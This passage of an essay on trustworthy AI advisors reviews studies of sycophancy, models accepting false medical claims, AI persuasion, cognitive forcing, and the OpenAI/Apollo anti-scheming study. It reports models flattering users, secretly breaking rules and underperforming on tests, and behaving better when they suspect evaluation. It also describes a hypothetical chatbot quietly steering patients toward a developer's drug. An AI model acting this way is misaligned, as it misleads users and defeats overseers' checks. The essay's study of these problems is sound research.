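Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with its user. It can arise because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly.

A sycophantic advisor is less useful as a check, because it repeats the user's errors as well as making its own. Take the earlier example of a doctor who is right about 80 of 100 patients and an AI that is right about 90. They disagree on 22 patients, and at least one of them is right about 96. Suppose the AI switches to the doctor's answer in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right.

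| | Independent AI | Sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Patients on whom they agree | 78 | 89 |
| Share of those on whom both are right | 95% | 87% |
| Best possible score for the pair from choosing between their answers | 96% | 88% |

The AI would agree with the doctor more often, but she would have less reason to be reassured by its agreement. She might not notice this, because she can't tell from a single case whether the AI would have given the same answer without hearing hers.

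*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy affects personal decisions. The 11 AI models studied endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received sycophantic answers about a conflict became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

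These conflicts have no agreed answers, so the experiments do not show that every participant judged worse. But someone who becomes more convinced because a program agreed with them has gained no evidence if the program agrees with nearly everyone. Participants also preferred the sycophantic answers, so satisfaction ratings can't reveal the problem and may reward it.

An advisor can also defer to a document because it looks official. Researchers tested 20 language models on more than a million prompts containing false medical claims, according to a CNA report on their study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The models accepted about 32% of the claims overall, almost 47% of those inserted into real hospital discharge notes, and 9% of those from posts on Reddit, a discussion site. They were also more likely to accept a claim when the prompt came from someone who claimed to be a senior clinician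 and endorsed it.

It is reasonable to trust hospital notes more than Reddit posts, but the models often failed to use medical knowledge to reject claims that were clearly wrong. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the source, because the Reddit posts contained common health myths, which may have been refuted many times in the models' training data. Putting the same claim in both kinds of text would isolate that effect. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while other models accepted up to 63.6% of false claims.

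The test measured only the models' answers. In a hospital, a doctor might catch the false claim, or she might treat the AI's repetition of the note as a second opinion and count the same evidence twice.

### Influence through good reasons

An advisor should change people's minds when its reasons are good and not when they are bad. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether influence works this way. In three of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who had a neutral chat about something else.

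| Human persuaders | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

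The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims, down from 37.

Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims, and their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. On this evidence, people's reactions are a weak safeguard against bad reasons.

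The evidence has limits. The researchers did not randomly vary how many claims were true, and restricting the AI changed the speed and length of its responses as well as the number of claims. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so people who talked to those models may have ended up better informed. Political positions cannot be scored against correct answers, so the experiments cannot show whether people's opinions improved. The AI also had instructions to persuade, which an advisor need not have.

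Most of the AI's effect had also disappeared five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less when people decide immediately after the conversation. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

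Shortening an AI's messages to limit undue influence would hold back good reasons along with bad ones. When the researchers restricted the AI, people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, and so did their ratings of its arguments. A better test would keep length and the number of claims fixed, vary only whether the claims are true, and measure how much people change their views in each case.

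### Honest aims

An advisor can be accurate on nearly every question and still serve someone other than its user. Suppose a medical chatbot gives sound advice in 990 of 1,000 conversations, but in the other ten it recommends an inferior drug that its developer profits from. Those ten lower its accuracy by only one percentage point, so an ordinary test would barely show the problem.

The developer could introduce the distortion. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that trusted AI advisors could warn governments and the public about dangers, including those from AI. He accepts that the companies building them have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks, and that many groups will falsely claim to offer truthful AI. Hackenburg and colleagues add that developers could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A user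 who sees only the advice cannot see that decision.

The AI's training could also cause the distortion without anyone intending it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested models for "covert actions", including secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained models to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting, and the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

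Part of this apparently large improvement may disappear when a model has no sign that anyone is testing it. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The study concerned AI that carries out tasks. An advisor has fewer ways to break rules, but it can still withhold a relevant fact that its user may have no other way to learn.

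Researchers could test an AI advisor for bias by asking it the same question twice and swapping who benefits from the answer. For example, if a chatbot recommends its developer's product over a rival's, they could swap the two products' names and leave the features unchanged. An honest advisor should still recommend the same features, even though they are now under the rival's name. This would catch a simple commercial bias, but it wouldn't catch an AI that recognises the test.

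### Keeping the person thinking

Even a good AI advisor may leave people with little reason to think. Cognitive forcing arranges the decision so that they have to consider the case themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such arrangements with 199 people, who decided how to replace ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before the AI's suggestion appeared, and could then change their decision. Others saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and others had to wait for it.

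People with cognitive forcing followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the AI's suggestion and an explanation, though they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Cognitive forcing helped people who generally enjoy mental effort more than it helped others, so the people most inclined to accept advice without thinking may benefit least.

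The arrangements also take time. A 30-second wait for each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. The same wait would noticeably lengthen the short visits at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. A hospital might reserve the wait for cases where a mistake would do serious harm, if it could identify those cases in advance.

Asking people to decide first takes less time, but it can make them too attached to their own answer, as the radiologists in the knee study may have been. Li and Steyvers's participants also decided first, yet they accepted enough good advice to gain an average of 18 percentage points. They got feedback after every trial, and most had an AI whose confidence was informative. Comparing the studies suggests that deciding first doesn't always make people stubborn, but neither study varied the order, so we can't tell which difference between them mattered.

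### Conflicts between the requirements

Strict prediction sets improve accuracy by preventing people from overruling the AI. Yet Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard its output. Such a system would probably have to let people choose an answer outside the set, and in the photograph experiment people did worse when they could. A compromise would be to allow this only after the person gives a reason or consults a colleague, but that would use some of the time the system was meant to save.

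Aligned confidence can conflict with independence from the user. Calibrating an AI for each level of a doctor's confidence requires her first opinion, which a sycophantic AI would copy. A designer could have the AI answer without seeing the doctor's opinion, then have a second program adjust only the AI's stated confidence, using records of how often each combination of opinions had been right.

The hardest conflict may be commercial. People preferred the sycophantic answers that made them surer of themselves and disliked the designs that made them think, so a company that chooses features by user ratings would tend to keep the sycophantic answers and remove those designs. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a later essay by Goldhaber, compares a good advisor to a doctor, who serves the patient's health and not just their wishes. But a developer who builds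 an advisor to put a user's long-term interests above her present wishes needs some view of what those interests are, and the user may reasonably object to it.

### Testing how an advisor reasons

Goldhaber's essay proposes "Epistemic Virtue Evals", tests of whether an AI has the reasoning habits people would want in a trusted advisor. The essay reports no results and does not specify the tests, but existing experiments suggest some. Testers could give an AI the same evidence from users with opposite opinions and check whether its conclusion changes. They could also put the same false claim in a hospital note and in a Reddit post and compare its responses, or check whether it is less confident on the questions it gets wrong.

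Such tests could be especially useful for decisions whose results arrive late or never, such as how a government should respond to a new technology. Nobody can check that advice against a known correct answer, but testers can still see whether the AI ignored contrary evidence. Goldhaber admits that it may be too hard to verify whether advice is wise. A commenter on the later essay adds that AI improves fastest in fields with plentiful data or feedback, such as games, mathematics and programming, and may lag in philosophy and long-term strategy, where people most need sound advice and are least able to check it.

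Developers could also train an AI to pass the tests without improving its reasoning elsewhere, so testers would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. They would also need to test the advisor with real users, because an AI can reason well and still fail to help, as the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial did.
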